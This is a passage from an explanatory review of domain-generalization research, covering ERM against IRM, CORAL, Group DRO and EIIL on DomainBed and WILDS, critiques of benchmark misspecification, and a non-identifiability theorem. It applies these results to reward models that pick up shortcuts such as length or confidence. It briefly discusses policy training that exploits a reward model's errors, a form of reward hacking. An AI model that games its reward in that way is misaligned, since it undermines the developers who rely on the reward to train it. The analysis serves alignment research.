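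The table gives ERM's in-distribution score for nine of the datasets, followed by the out-of-distribution scores of ERM and the three methods compared with it. The measures differ between rows, but higher is always better.

| Task | What changes at test | ERM, in-distribution | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species in photographs | Camera trap | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
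| Tumors in tissue | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Genetic treatment of cells | Laboratory batch | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Properties of molecules | Molecular scaffold | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Land use from satellites | Year and region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Wealth from satellites (correlation) | Country | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
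| Star ratings of reviews | Reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Code completion | Code repository | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| Toxic comments | Identity mentioned | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

On the tenth dataset, wheat-head detection in new countries, Koh and colleagues compared ERM only with Group DRO, which scored 47.9% against ERM's 51.2%. Apart from the toxic comments, a rival method beat ERM only on the camera traps, where CORAL did better. Some of the differences are within the noise, since the tumor scores, for example, varied by six to eight points between repetitions. But IRM scored below ERM on all eight of the other tasks where Koh and colleagues tried it, sometimes by a wide margin.

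Poor model selection is a less convincing explanation for the other methods' results on WILDS than on DomainBed. Koh and colleagues chose settings on a validation set from environments that were in neither the training data nor the test data, such as a separate group of camera traps. This worked as well as pooled validation or better, perhaps because most WILDS datasets contain many environments that resemble one another. The other methods therefore had environment labels for training and were tuned on unseen environments, as in the test, but they still did worse than ERM. However, IRM's score of 8.2% on the cell images suggests that the penalty weights they tried were too large for that task, since a small enough weight would have given roughly ERM's 29.9%.

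A shortage of environments doesn't obviously explain these results either. The theory in the previous section requires more environments than spurious dimensions, and the molecule data has over 40,000 scaffolds (groups of molecules with a similar structure) in the training set alone. But the full dataset averages fewer than four molecules per scaffold, too few to tell whether a feature's relation to the label differs between scaffolds. Preference data split by rater could have the same problem if each rater judged only a few pairs.

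The product reviews are probably the closest of these tasks to preference data, because each environment is a person expressing opinions in text. The training set has reviews by 5,008 users, and the score is the 10th-percentile accuracy across users. ERM scored 53.8%. The other methods, which also used the identity of each reviewer, scored between 52.4% and 53.3%, so that information did not improve the score.

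### Why the toxic comments were an exception

In the CivilComments dataset, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Toxic comments in the training data mention certain demographic groups more often, so a model can learn to treat these mentions as a sign of toxicity. ERM classified 92.2% of all comments correctly. Koh and colleagues also measured accuracy separately on the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities, such as Black, Muslim or female. On the worst of these subsets, ERM's accuracy was only 56.0%, while group DRO's was 70.0%.

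This shift differs from the others because the identities in the test data all occur in the training data, and the task is to do well on each of them, including the rare ones. ERM can neglect a rare group because that group contributes little to the average loss, whereas Group DRO gives the group more weight when its loss is the highest. CORAL and IRM also gained about ten points, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their implementation, which showed the model the rare groups more often, and not to the invariance penalties.

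The gain also depended on identity being a named feature. Earlier research had shown that toxicity classifiers react to mentions of identity, so the dataset has a column for each of the eight identities. Group DRO could not have given more weight to harmless comments about Muslims without a record of which comments mention Muslims. The exception is evidence that training can reduce a shortcut once somebody has suspected it and labelled the data for it. A developer could do the same for length in reward models by grouping pairs according to whether the longer response won, but Group DRO offers no comparable help with a phrase or tone that nobody has thought to record.

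### Large-scale pretraining

For its five real datasets, DomainBed used networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that a network's accuracy on ImageNet mostly determined how well it would generalize. Later work supports the view that pretraining matters more than the choice between ordinary training (ERM) and an invariance method. *ERM++* (2023) improves the ERM baseline with better tuning, fuller use of the training data and a more careful choice of pretrained network. It also reports that the pretraining data often resembles the test environment more than the training environments do.

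Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, repeated the comparison with a model pretrained to match 400 million images from the web with their captions. Without further training, such a model can classify an image by finding the class name that fits it best, and it averaged 71.5% this way on DomainBed's five real datasets. Further training lowered the average to 65.5% with ERM and 65.0% with CORAL. The best method, CLIPood, reached 78.1%. It keeps the model close to its pretrained state by averaging the old and new weights and by using the pretrained text encoder to restrain the outputs. It has no invariance penalty like those in IRM and CORAL.

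Some methods now clearly beat plain ERM on DomainBed, but they mostly preserve what a model learned in pretraining. To test this, Teterwak and colleagues split the test images by how well the pretrained model had matched each one with its correct label.

| | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no further training | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
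| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training on the test environment too | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Every method did badly on the poorly matched images. The best methods scored about ten points higher than ERM on them, but almost 19 points lower than a model that had also trained on the test environment. The methods did badly partly because these images are harder, since the score in the last row falls on them too.

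Invariance penalties can even harm pretrained models. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that imposing invariance directly on a pretrained image model gave worse results than standard fine-tuning. They think the penalty erases useful detail from pretraining. They got better results by training the model to recognize styles, such as pixel art, and requiring only the final classification step to ignore them. They also doubt that the usual benchmarks still contain anything new to a model trained on much of the web. When they made a model partly forget the kinds of image in DomainNet, its accuracy on sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%. Some of that drop may reflect general damage, because the model's average over 33 other datasets also fell by more than five points.

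A reward model starts from a pretrained language model, so the same reasoning probably applies. If pretraining has given the model a good representation of accuracy, gentle training on preferences may preserve it better than an invariance penalty would. But pretraining also gives the model representations of tone, length and flattery, and we can't tell from these image results which representations a reward model will use.

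### Environment information as an input

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) still describes pooled ERM as hard to beat on the standard benchmarks. Its explanation is that in most of the image datasets, one classifier is best for every environment. For example, a dog should be labeled "dog" in both a photograph and a sketch. A sufficiently flexible model can learn that classifier from pooled data, so information about the environment adds nothing. Zhou and colleagues (2026) did obtain the lead of seven to eight points for IRM described in the previous section, but on versions of Colored MNIST, where the experimenters again controlled the shortcut.

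Sometimes the best answer depends on the environment, which Zhu and colleagues call posterior drift. People who label the same sentence often disagree about whether it is positive or offensive, so if each annotator is an environment, no single classifier is right for all of them. Zhu and colleagues propose giving the model a description of the environment as an additional input, both in training and in use. They prove that this raises the best possible accuracy by at least γε/2 under two conditions. Given the sentence and the description, the most likely label must be more probable than the runner-up by at least γ, and the best answer must differ between two randomly drawn descriptions with probability at least ε. For example, if γ is 0.5 and ε is 0.4, the gain is at least ten percentage points.

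They tested the idea on sentiment ratings by 1,481 annotators, who disagreed about 40% of the time. Pooled ERM and Group DRO both predicted an annotator's rating with 49.1% accuracy, CORAL with 48.4% and IRM with 48.1%. Ordinary training with the annotator's profile added to the text reached 90.5%. This large gain calls for some caution because the profile lists a dozen attributes, including age, region, income and politics, which nearly identify a person. If the same annotators appear in the training and test data, the model may have learned the habits of individuals rather than of groups. On the WILDS product reviews, where the test reviewers are new, adding 20 other reviews by the same person raised average accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%. On PACS, the benefit disappeared for the largest of the caption-trained models.

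Preference data surely has posterior drift, because raters disagree, and a reward model that is given the rater's identity should predict choices better. But using environment labels this way is close to the opposite of invariance. In the invented preference table, a model that received the week as an input would learn a large bonus for length in week 1 and none in week 4. Its predictions would improve in both weeks, but it would still use the shortcut whenever the input was "week 1". To train a policy, the developer would have to decide which week, or which kind of rater, to enter as the input, and could not base that choice on prediction accuracy.

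## Do these benchmarks test spurious features at all?

ERM's good scores on DomainBed and WILDS count against invariance methods only if relying on spurious features would lower a model's accuracy on those benchmarks. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that on most of the leading benchmarks it doesn't. They call these benchmarks misspecified because, although the test data come from new environments, the spurious relations haven't changed in a way that lowers ERM's accuracy. Their evidence is a pattern that other researchers had seen as good news.

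### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to large neural networks. They tested each one on new examples from its training distribution and on examples from a different distribution, then plotted one accuracy against the other. For many pairs of datasets, the points fell close to a rising straight line. The line accounted for 98% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy on satellite images from later years, and more than 99% on a re-collected ImageNet test set. (The fit is looser without the plots' rescaled axes, which stretch differences near 0% and 100%.) Training for longer, using more data or changing hyperparameters moved a model along the line but not off it. On the tumor images, however, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from 50%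 to 95% at the new one.

The line is surprising if spurious features matter. A model that relies more on a spurious feature should do better on data like its training data and worse on other data, so plotting the second score against the first for such models should give a downward slope. Many researchers concluded that harmful spurious features are uncommon in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues conclude instead that the benchmarks lack the distribution shifts that would expose these features.

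### How far a spurious relation has to weaken

An invented example with two features shows why a new environment isn't enough. A model has to tell cows from camels. Let Y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let the model see two measurements of each photograph:

shape = Y + noise,  background = mY + noise.

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Shape is invariant. The number m is the strength of the link between animal and background, and it equals 1 in the training data. The model adds shape to w times background and answers "cow" if the total is positive. Its accuracy is

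F((1 + mw) / √(1 + w²)),

where F(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With m = 1 the best weight is w = 1, so ERM relies on both features equally.

| Weight on background | Training distribution (m = 1) | Slightly weaker link (m = 0.8) | No link (m = 0) | Reversed link (m = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (shape only) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
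| 1 (ERM) | 92.1% | 89.8% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

At m = 0.8, the shift lowers ERM's accuracy by more than two points, but ERM still beats the invariant classifier by almost six. A researcher running this benchmark would see a real drop in accuracy, a rising line across the three models, and an invariance method that did worse than ERM. ERM falls behind the shape-only classifier when m is below √2 − 1, about 0.41.

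In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, three of the same researchers stated the general condition that a benchmark is a reliable test when the non-causal correlations either reverse out of distribution or become weak enough relative to the noise. They also showed that benchmarks with such a reversal do not have a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

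### Which benchmarks qualify

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the research, reports that many well-known image datasets in DomainBed and WILDS fail this standard. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues did find that spurious correlations were a concern in CivilComments, where Group DRO had clearly outperformed ERM. For future benchmarks, they suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

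Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, had already reached a similar diagnosis by measuring the shifts directly. They distinguish diversity shift, where one environment has features that the other lacks, from correlation shift, where both environments have a feature but it relates differently to the label. For features with separate values z, their measure of correlation shift is

½ Σ_z √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|,

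where p gives probabilities in training, q gives them at test, and y is the label. In Colored MNIST, each color appears in about half the images, and the chance that it matches the label falls from 85% to 10%. Color alone therefore contributes 0.75, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1.

Nobody knows the features of real images in advance, so Ye and colleagues trained a network to recognize which environment an example came from and used the features it learned. Diversity shift dominated in three DomainBed datasets (PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita) and in the tumor images from WILDS. Correlation shift dominated in Colored MNIST, the NICO photographs and a modified version of the CelebA celebrity portraits. On the four datasets with diversity shift, ERM averaged 70.5% accuracy, IRM 70.3% and the best of 15 alternatives to ERM 71.1%. Most of the alternatives beat ERM on only one kind of dataset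 or on neither. For Colored MNIST and CelebA, however, Ye and colleagues chose the algorithms' settings using data from the test environment.

Later work also suggests that the older benchmarks covered a narrow range. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), work on NICO++, a larger successor to NICO, showed this by measuring both kinds of shift. For text, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked how well out-of-distribution datasets for question answering reveal reliance on shortcuts that researchers had already documented in question-answering models. They found that the datasets differed vastly.

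The best method differs even among benchmarks used specifically for spurious correlations. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods. The best method on Waterbirds, a task where the background usually matches the type of bird, was the second worst on NICO++. Bell and colleagues propose that a valid benchmark should make ERM fail on some groups, give different methods different scores, and agree most with benchmarks that pose a similar difficulty.

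To measure that difficulty, they train one model with ERM and another with extra weight on rare groups, then compare the probabilities the two models assign to the correct labels in the worst group. K is the logarithm of the second model's probability divided by the first's. It was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and 1.00 for CivilComments, but −0.47 for NICO++, where spurious correlation is apparently not the main difficulty. ImageNetBG, a benchmark about image backgrounds, met none of the three requirements, since ERM did almost equally well on every group. Computing K requires a label for the suspected feature, so this method can validate a benchmark only for features that somebody has named.

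### How the choice of models affects the line

A rising line is weaker evidence against a benchmark than it may seem, because it also depends on which models researchers plot. The three models in the invented example differ only in how much they use the background. Suppose instead that every model uses w = 1, but some measure both features with twice the noise. On the training distribution, a precise model scores 92.1% and a noisy one 76.0%. Where the link has vanished, they score 76.0% and 63.8%. These points lie on a rising line, even though the shift hurts both models and each would do better after the shift if it ignored the background.

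Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed that the choice of models can hide an inverse correlation between accuracy on familiar and new data. They took ten networks that the WILDS researchers had trained on tumor images with different random seeds, and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Among the versions of any one network, those with higher accuracy at the training hospitals tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern became clearer when they trained 24 classifiers at a time with a penalty that pushed them to use different features. It disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions with ten passes. They also found inverse correlations, to varying extents, in four of five other datasets, but acknowledge that it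 is hard to estimate how common such cases are.

Their result matters for model selection because a study that relies on pooled validation can miss methods that give up some in-distribution accuracy to do better elsewhere. A developer who picks the reward model with the highest accuracy on held-out preference pairs takes the same risk. More data from the same source wouldn't remove it, since a larger sample would have the same biases.

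Noisy labels make a negative correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy more likely. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained over 400 networks on satellite images from a dataset whose designers had artificially linked geographic region to the label, then tested them on the ordinary WILDS test set. With clean training labels, the two accuracies rose together despite the planted spurious feature. With heavy label noise, the correlation was negative among networks that had memorized the training set but still positive among those that hadn't fully memorized it. Preference data have noisy labels too, so a reward model that memorized its training pairs could be at similar risk.

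### Subsets where better models do worse

A spurious feature may mislead models on only part of a test set, and an average over the whole set can hide this. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such parts with a method they call OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 varied models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model got right. For a chosen size S, they then looked for the S examples that minimize

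corr(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the chosen examples),

where the correlation runs across models. There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. OODSelect therefore gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty that keeps their sum close to S. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues measured the final correlation on models that had played no part in the search.

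The full test sets all showed accuracy on the line, with correlations of 0.89 for the camera traps, 0.86 for the chest X-rays and 0.81 for PACS. The table gives the largest subset found in each test set with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Test set | Examples | Largest subset with an inverse correlation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
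| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumors, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in a new photo collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumors, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Animals at a new camera trap (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The selected images differ from the rest in some recognizable ways. At the camera trap, OODSelect tended to select partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, and to leave out bobcats centered in daylight pictures. The selected X-rays differed from the rest in patients' sex and race and in how often they showed support devices. Devices are a plausible shortcut. Stanford HAI describes an earlier dataset in which images of collapsed lungs often included the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would miss patients who haven't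 been treated yet.

For most datasets, though, nobody could say what the selected examples had in common. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used language and vision models to describe the difference. The descriptions included "frost" and "motion blur", but the results were inconsistent. OODSelect can therefore find failures without anyone naming the shortcut, as long as there is correctly labeled data from the new environment.

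Because the search selects for failure, some of what it finds could be due to chance. The test on unseen models makes pure chance unlikely, and the inverse correlation was weaker but still present when the search and the test used different architecture families. Random subsets kept the positive correlation of the full set. On the images that models most often got wrong, the correlation was near zero, so the method does more than collect hard cases.

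Wrong labels in the test set may still explain part of the result. In a task with two classes, a model that gives the true answer 90% of the time scores 10% on wrongly labeled images, and a model that gives it 80% of the time scores 20%. Because the better model scores lower on these images, the search would select them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues cite the near-zero correlation among the most misclassified images as evidence against this explanation, but that group could include both wrongly labeled images and images that are merely difficult.

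A subset where the better model does worse can also be large even if the model loses little accuracy on it. Suppose a better model gains 50 points on a quarter of the images and loses two points on the rest. It gains 11 points overall but does worse on three-quarters of the images. A correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues wrote in the preprint that accuracy on the line "is often" an artifact of aggregation. Salaudeen and colleagues changed this to "can be" in the conference version, which is closer to what their method can establish. The search finds such subsets but doesn't estimate how often a new environment would consist mostly of those examples.

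### Natural shifts and shifts produced by an optimizer

Defenders of the benchmarks can reasonably reply that the WILDS data come from actual hospitals, cameras and countries. If spurious relations seldom reverse in such places, ERM's record is informative about the shifts that most users face. *When Shift Happens* (2025) cites similar evidence from a comparison on real tabular data, in which ordinary methods matched or beat IRM and Group DRO. This may be because the columns of a table are mostly causes of the label. But in synthetic tests that varied the mix of causes and effects, ordinary methods still did well when some columns were effects of the label, though no method was best in every test.

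Some researchers go further and hold that a correlation which persists across environments isn't spurious at all. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues disagree, citing the link between occupation and gender. That link may hold in both the training and test data, so a recommendation system that uses it can score well on average while serving some people badly.

The criticism that these benchmarks are misspecified also provides no evidence that invariance methods work. In Colored MNIST, the relation between color and label does reverse, but IRM clearly beat ERM only when settings were chosen using test data. On CivilComments, IRM's gain came from showing the model rare groups more often. Neither result shows how the methods would compare on a large, realistic benchmark where unnamed spurious relations reverse.

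The first premise of the pessimistic argument should therefore be narrowed to the claim that invariance methods rarely beat ERM under typical natural shifts. A reward model faces such shifts when users bring new topics or a developer hires new raters. Policy training creates a different kind of shift because it favors whichever responses score highest, whether or not they deserve to. Natural shifts, such as photos of camels on grass, aren't selected to fool the classifier. OODSelect's bias toward failures makes it weaker evidence about ordinary environments. That bias matters less for policy training, which also searches for cases that the reward model gets wrong and can make a rare kind of failure common if it raises the reward.

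## Why inputs and labels alone cannot identify the invariant features

IRM, CORAL and Group DRO all need environment labels, which a developer worried about an unnamed feature often lacks. Several teams have therefore tried to infer the environments from the inputs and labels alone. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that no such method can work in every case. Their proof supports the second premise of the pessimistic argument. A small example illustrates the main idea.

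### Two processes, one dataset

The example has a label Y and two features, X₁ and X₂, each either 0 or 1. The data come from two equally large environments, but nobody recorded which environment each data point came from. In the pooled data, X₁ equals the label 75% of the time and X₂ equals it 85% of the time. Lin and colleagues give two processes that could have produced these data.

In the first process, X₁ is a coin toss, and Y copies it with probability 75% in both environments. X₂ then copies Y with probability 80% in one environment and 90% in the other, so X₁ is invariant and X₂ is spurious. Colored MNIST works this way, with the digit's shape as X₁ and its color as X₂.

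In the second process, X₂ is the coin toss, and Y copies it with probability 85% in both environments. X₁ then copies Y, with probability 80% in one environment and 70% in the other. Now X₂ is invariant and X₁ is spurious.

Given the label, X₁ and X₂ match it independently, so the probability that both match is the product of their separate probabilities. Under the first process, this is 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.6 in one environment and 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675 in the other, which average 0.6375. Under the second, it is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 and 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.595, which also average 0.6375.

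| Which features equal the label | First process, environments 1 and 2 | Second process, environments 1 and 2 | Pooled data, either process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.600 and 0.675 | 0.680 and 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| Only X₁ | 0.150 and 0.075 | 0.120 and 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Only X₂ | 0.200 and 0.225 | 0.170 and 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.050 and 0.025 | 0.030 and 0.045 | 0.0375 |

The pooled data are the same under both processes, so no analysis of them can show which feature is invariant. Anyone who knew which environment each example came from could find the invariant feature by checking which one matches the label equally often in both environments.

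The choice matters once the spurious relation changes. Suppose that in a new environment the spurious feature equals the label only 10% of the time. A model that follows X₁ is then right 75% of the time if the first process is the true one and 10% of the time if the second is. A model that follows X₂ is right 10% and 85% of the time, respectively. A model that hedges by tossing a coin whenever the two features disagree is right 42.5% and 47.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing the label at random.

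The same numbers could describe preference data. In an invented set of 10,000 comparisons, each pairs a correct response with an incorrect one, and one of the two sounds more confident. The winner is both correct and confident in 6,375 comparisons, correct but less confident in 1,125, confident but wrong in 2,125, and neither in 375. Perhaps raters pick the correct response 75% of the time in every batch, while the confident one wins 80% of the time in an early batch and 90% in a later one, after a change in the models that write the responses. Or perhaps raters are biased toward confidence and pick the confident response 85% of the time in every batch, while the correct one wins 80% of the time early on and 70% later, when the prompts are harder to check. A reward model trained without the batch column is trained on the same data in both cases.

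### The general result

Lin and colleagues generalize the example with a structural causal model, which computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. The invariant features are the direct causes of the label. The input can be any scrambled version of the features, as long as different feature values never produce the same input. The data come from several environments, but they don't record which environment each example came from.

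According to Theorem 1, if these conditions hold and the joint distribution of the spurious features and the label is not zero, a second process exists that produces exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels. At least one feature that was spurious in the original process is invariant in the second.

The proof uses the fact that a joint distribution can be factored in any order. With Xᵥ for the invariant features and Xₛ for the spurious ones,

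P(Xᵥ, Xₛ, Y) = P(Xᵥ) · P(Y | Xᵥ) · P(Xₛ | Y, Xᵥ) = P(Xₛ) · P(Y | Xₛ) · P(Xᵥ | Y, Xₛ).

The first product describes a process that draws Xᵥ, produces the label from it, and then draws Xₛ, while the second describes one that starts from Xₛ. A rule plus a random number can reproduce any conditional probability. For example, a computer can draw X₂, then draw a number between 0 and 1, and set Y equal to X₂ if the number is below 0.85. When there are several invariant features, the proof makes one of them spurious, keeps the rest invariant, and makes all the formerly spurious features invariant.

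The proof matches only the pooled distribution and doesn't divide the second process into environments. The example shows how to divide it, since a pooled agreement rate of 75% can be the average of 80% in one environment and 70% in another.

Collecting more examples of the same kind can't solve the problem, because the theorem already assumes perfect knowledge of the distribution. A larger model can't solve it either. Gu et al. and Zhou et al. found limits of a different kind. In their hard cases, the data determine the answer, but the answer is hard to compute.

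*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) shows the same obstacle in graph data. Its example uses graphs made of two pieces, one invariant and one spurious. When the environments are mixed, both pieces predict the label equally well, so even a rule such as "distrust the stronger predictor" cannot identify the spurious one. In the paper's experiments, two methods that infer environments for graphs failed to find the right ones and did worse than ERM.

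### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible process, but a method could still succeed on the processes that actually occur. When several explanations fit the data equally well, which one a method learns depends on its built-in preferences, called its inductive bias. For instance, if shortcuts are usually easier to learn than the features that matter, a method that discounts whatever a network learns first will often be right.

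The theorem matters even though all learning from examples depends on assumptions that the examples can't prove, because ordinary prediction has a safeguard that is missing here. If ERM's inductive bias suits a task badly, its accuracy on held-back examples will be poor. But held-back examples from the same source won't reveal that a method has picked the wrong feature as invariant, as pooled validation on Colored MNIST showed. Lin and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state the inductive bias of such methods explicitly.

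They also identify the assumptions behind four well-known methods that do without environment labels in training.

| Method | What it does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) | Uses a first model to split the data into two artificial environments, then applies an invariance method | The first model relies mainly on the spurious feature |
| Learning from failures | Trains a biased model and a second model together, and gives the second model more of the examples on which the biased one does badly | The biased model relies mainly on the spurious feature |
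| Just Train Twice | Trains a model with ERM, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong | The first model's errors are mostly cases where the spurious feature misleads |
| Heterogeneous risk minimization | Alternates between inferring environments and learning invariant features from them | Spurious features differ more between the inferred groups than causal ones do |

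The first three methods use essentially the same signal, a first model's mistakes. If that model has learned to recognize waterbirds by the water behind them, it will misclassify waterbirds on land, and its mistakes will mark the images where the shortcut fails. But if it has learned the right feature, its mistakes will mark the images where that feature fails, and the second stage will train a model to ignore the right feature.

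### How EIIL works

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, introduced EIIL, which has three steps.

1. Train a reference model Φ, usually with ERM.
2. Keep Φ fixed and give each example i a probability qᵢ(e) of belonging to environment e. Adjust these probabilities to make the IRM penalty as large as possible.
3. Keep the probabilities fixed and train a new model from scratch, using IRM or Group DRO with the inferred environments.

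The quantity to maximize in the second step is the size of the derivative

dRᵉ(w·Φ, q)/dw at w = 1, where Rᵉ(w·Φ, q) = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) · loss(w·Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ).

This is the derivative from the IRM penalty. IRM trains a model to make the derivative small in fixed environments, whereas EIIL holds a model fixed and searches for environments that make it large.

On Colored MNIST, the reference model follows color and is about 85% confident in each prediction. The most revealing split puts every image whose color matches its label into one environment and all the others into a second. The model should be more confident in the first environment, where it is always right, and should reverse its predictions in the second, where it is always wrong. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, so an invariance method will keep shape and discard color. Color matches the label 100% of the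 time in one environment and 0% in the other, a much larger difference than the 80% and 90% in the original environments. This probably explains why EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the true environment labels.

EIIL's freedom to put any example in any environment is also a weakness. If it put examples with Y = 1 in one environment and Y = 0 in the other, every feature would appear unstable, including the invariant ones. Creager and colleagues studied a simplified version of EIIL that first groups examples by the reference model's confidence, and found that sorting by label within each group is one of several equally good splits. Lin and colleagues proved that their framework for learning environments discards invariant features if it can assign each example separately, as EIIL does.

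On two standard benchmarks, EIIL recovered most of the benefit of group labels.

| | ERM | EIIL | Group DRO with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, average | 97.3% | 96.9% | 96.6% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |
| CivilComments, average | 92.0% | 90.5% | 89.0% |

Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, of which only 56 show waterbirds on land, the group on which ERM performs worst. EIIL grouped most of the images of birds on unusual backgrounds into one environment, although it was given no background labels. It worked better when its reference model had not finished training. Creager and colleagues suspect that this is because ERM relies on easy features, such as the background, early in training.

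The CivilComments result did depend on group labels, because Creager and colleagues chose the settings of all the methods, including EIIL, by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Measuring that accuracy requires a record of the identities that each comment mentions. The gain from 61.6% to 67.0% is therefore evidence that training can work without this record, but not that choosing the settings can.

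Creager and colleagues also tested the assumption about the reference model by changing how many labels in Colored MNIST were wrong. When more than 20% were wrong, color predicted the labels better than shape, so the reference model learned color and EIIL did at least as well as IRM. When fewer than 10% were wrong, shape was the better predictor and the reference model learned it, so ERM did well and EIIL failed. EIIL worked at every noise level when they replaced the reference model with a rule that looks only at color, but writing that rule requires knowing the shortcut in advance.

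### Swapping the roles of shape and color

Lin and colleagues turned each of their two processes into an image dataset. In the first, Colored MNIST, shape is invariant. In the second, color is invariant and matches the label 85% of the time in every environment, while shape matches the label 80% and 70% of the time in the two training environments and 10% at test. Without environment labels, the two training sets are statistically identical. The table gives test accuracy.

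| Method | Environment labels? | Colored MNIST (shape is invariant) | Swapped version (color is invariant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM given only the invariant feature | not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Of the three methods without environment labels, EIIL did best on the first dataset and by far the worst on the second. On both, the reference model followed color, EIIL built environments in which color was unstable, and the final model learned shape. EIIL's training accuracy was also nearly the same, at 72.5% and 74.0%, so a developer could not have detected the failure from the training results. ERM and learning from failures followed color on both datasets. Only IRM, which had the environment labels, did well on both.

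Better tuning on the pooled data wouldn't solve this problem, since any setting that makes a method choose shape on one dataset will make it choose shape on the other. But a pair of artificial datasets can't show how often real data resembles the swapped version.

Another experiment by Lin and colleagues shows how quickly EIIL's advantage can turn into a disadvantage. They simulated data in which one feature has a stable relation to the label and another has a relation that changes halfway through the training data. They varied the strength of both features and tested the models in four environments. In the table, strength is the probability, set by the simulation, that a feature points to the right label. For the changing feature, it is the average over the two halves of the training data.

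| Stable feature | Changing feature | ERM | EIIL | EIIL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 75.4% | 38.4% | −37.0 |
| 90% | 90% | 68.7% | 50.8% | −17.9 |
| 90% | 95% | 60.6% | 62.0% | +1.4 |
| 80% | 85% | 59.7% | 64.9% | +5.2 |
| 80% | 90% | 55.9% | 68.4% | +12.5 |
| 80% | 95% | 52.9% | 70.1% | +17.2 |

EIIL did better than ERM only when the changing feature was stronger than the stable one, and its lead grew with the difference in strength. When the stable feature was slightly stronger, EIIL did worse than chance. Heterogeneous risk minimization scored 50% in all six cases, so it apparently learned nothing useful.

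Results on real data were mixed. In a test on satellite records of land cover in Africa, after training on other continents, EIIL raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.8%. On a CelebA task where gender was a shortcut for smiling, it raised accuracy in the worst test environment only from 47.6% to 50.5%. On house prices, EIIL's average squared error was 0.96, twice ERM's 0.48, while heterogeneous risk minimization's was 0.46. A developer with only inputs and labels couldn't have predicted which of these outcomes would occur.

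### What group labels contribute

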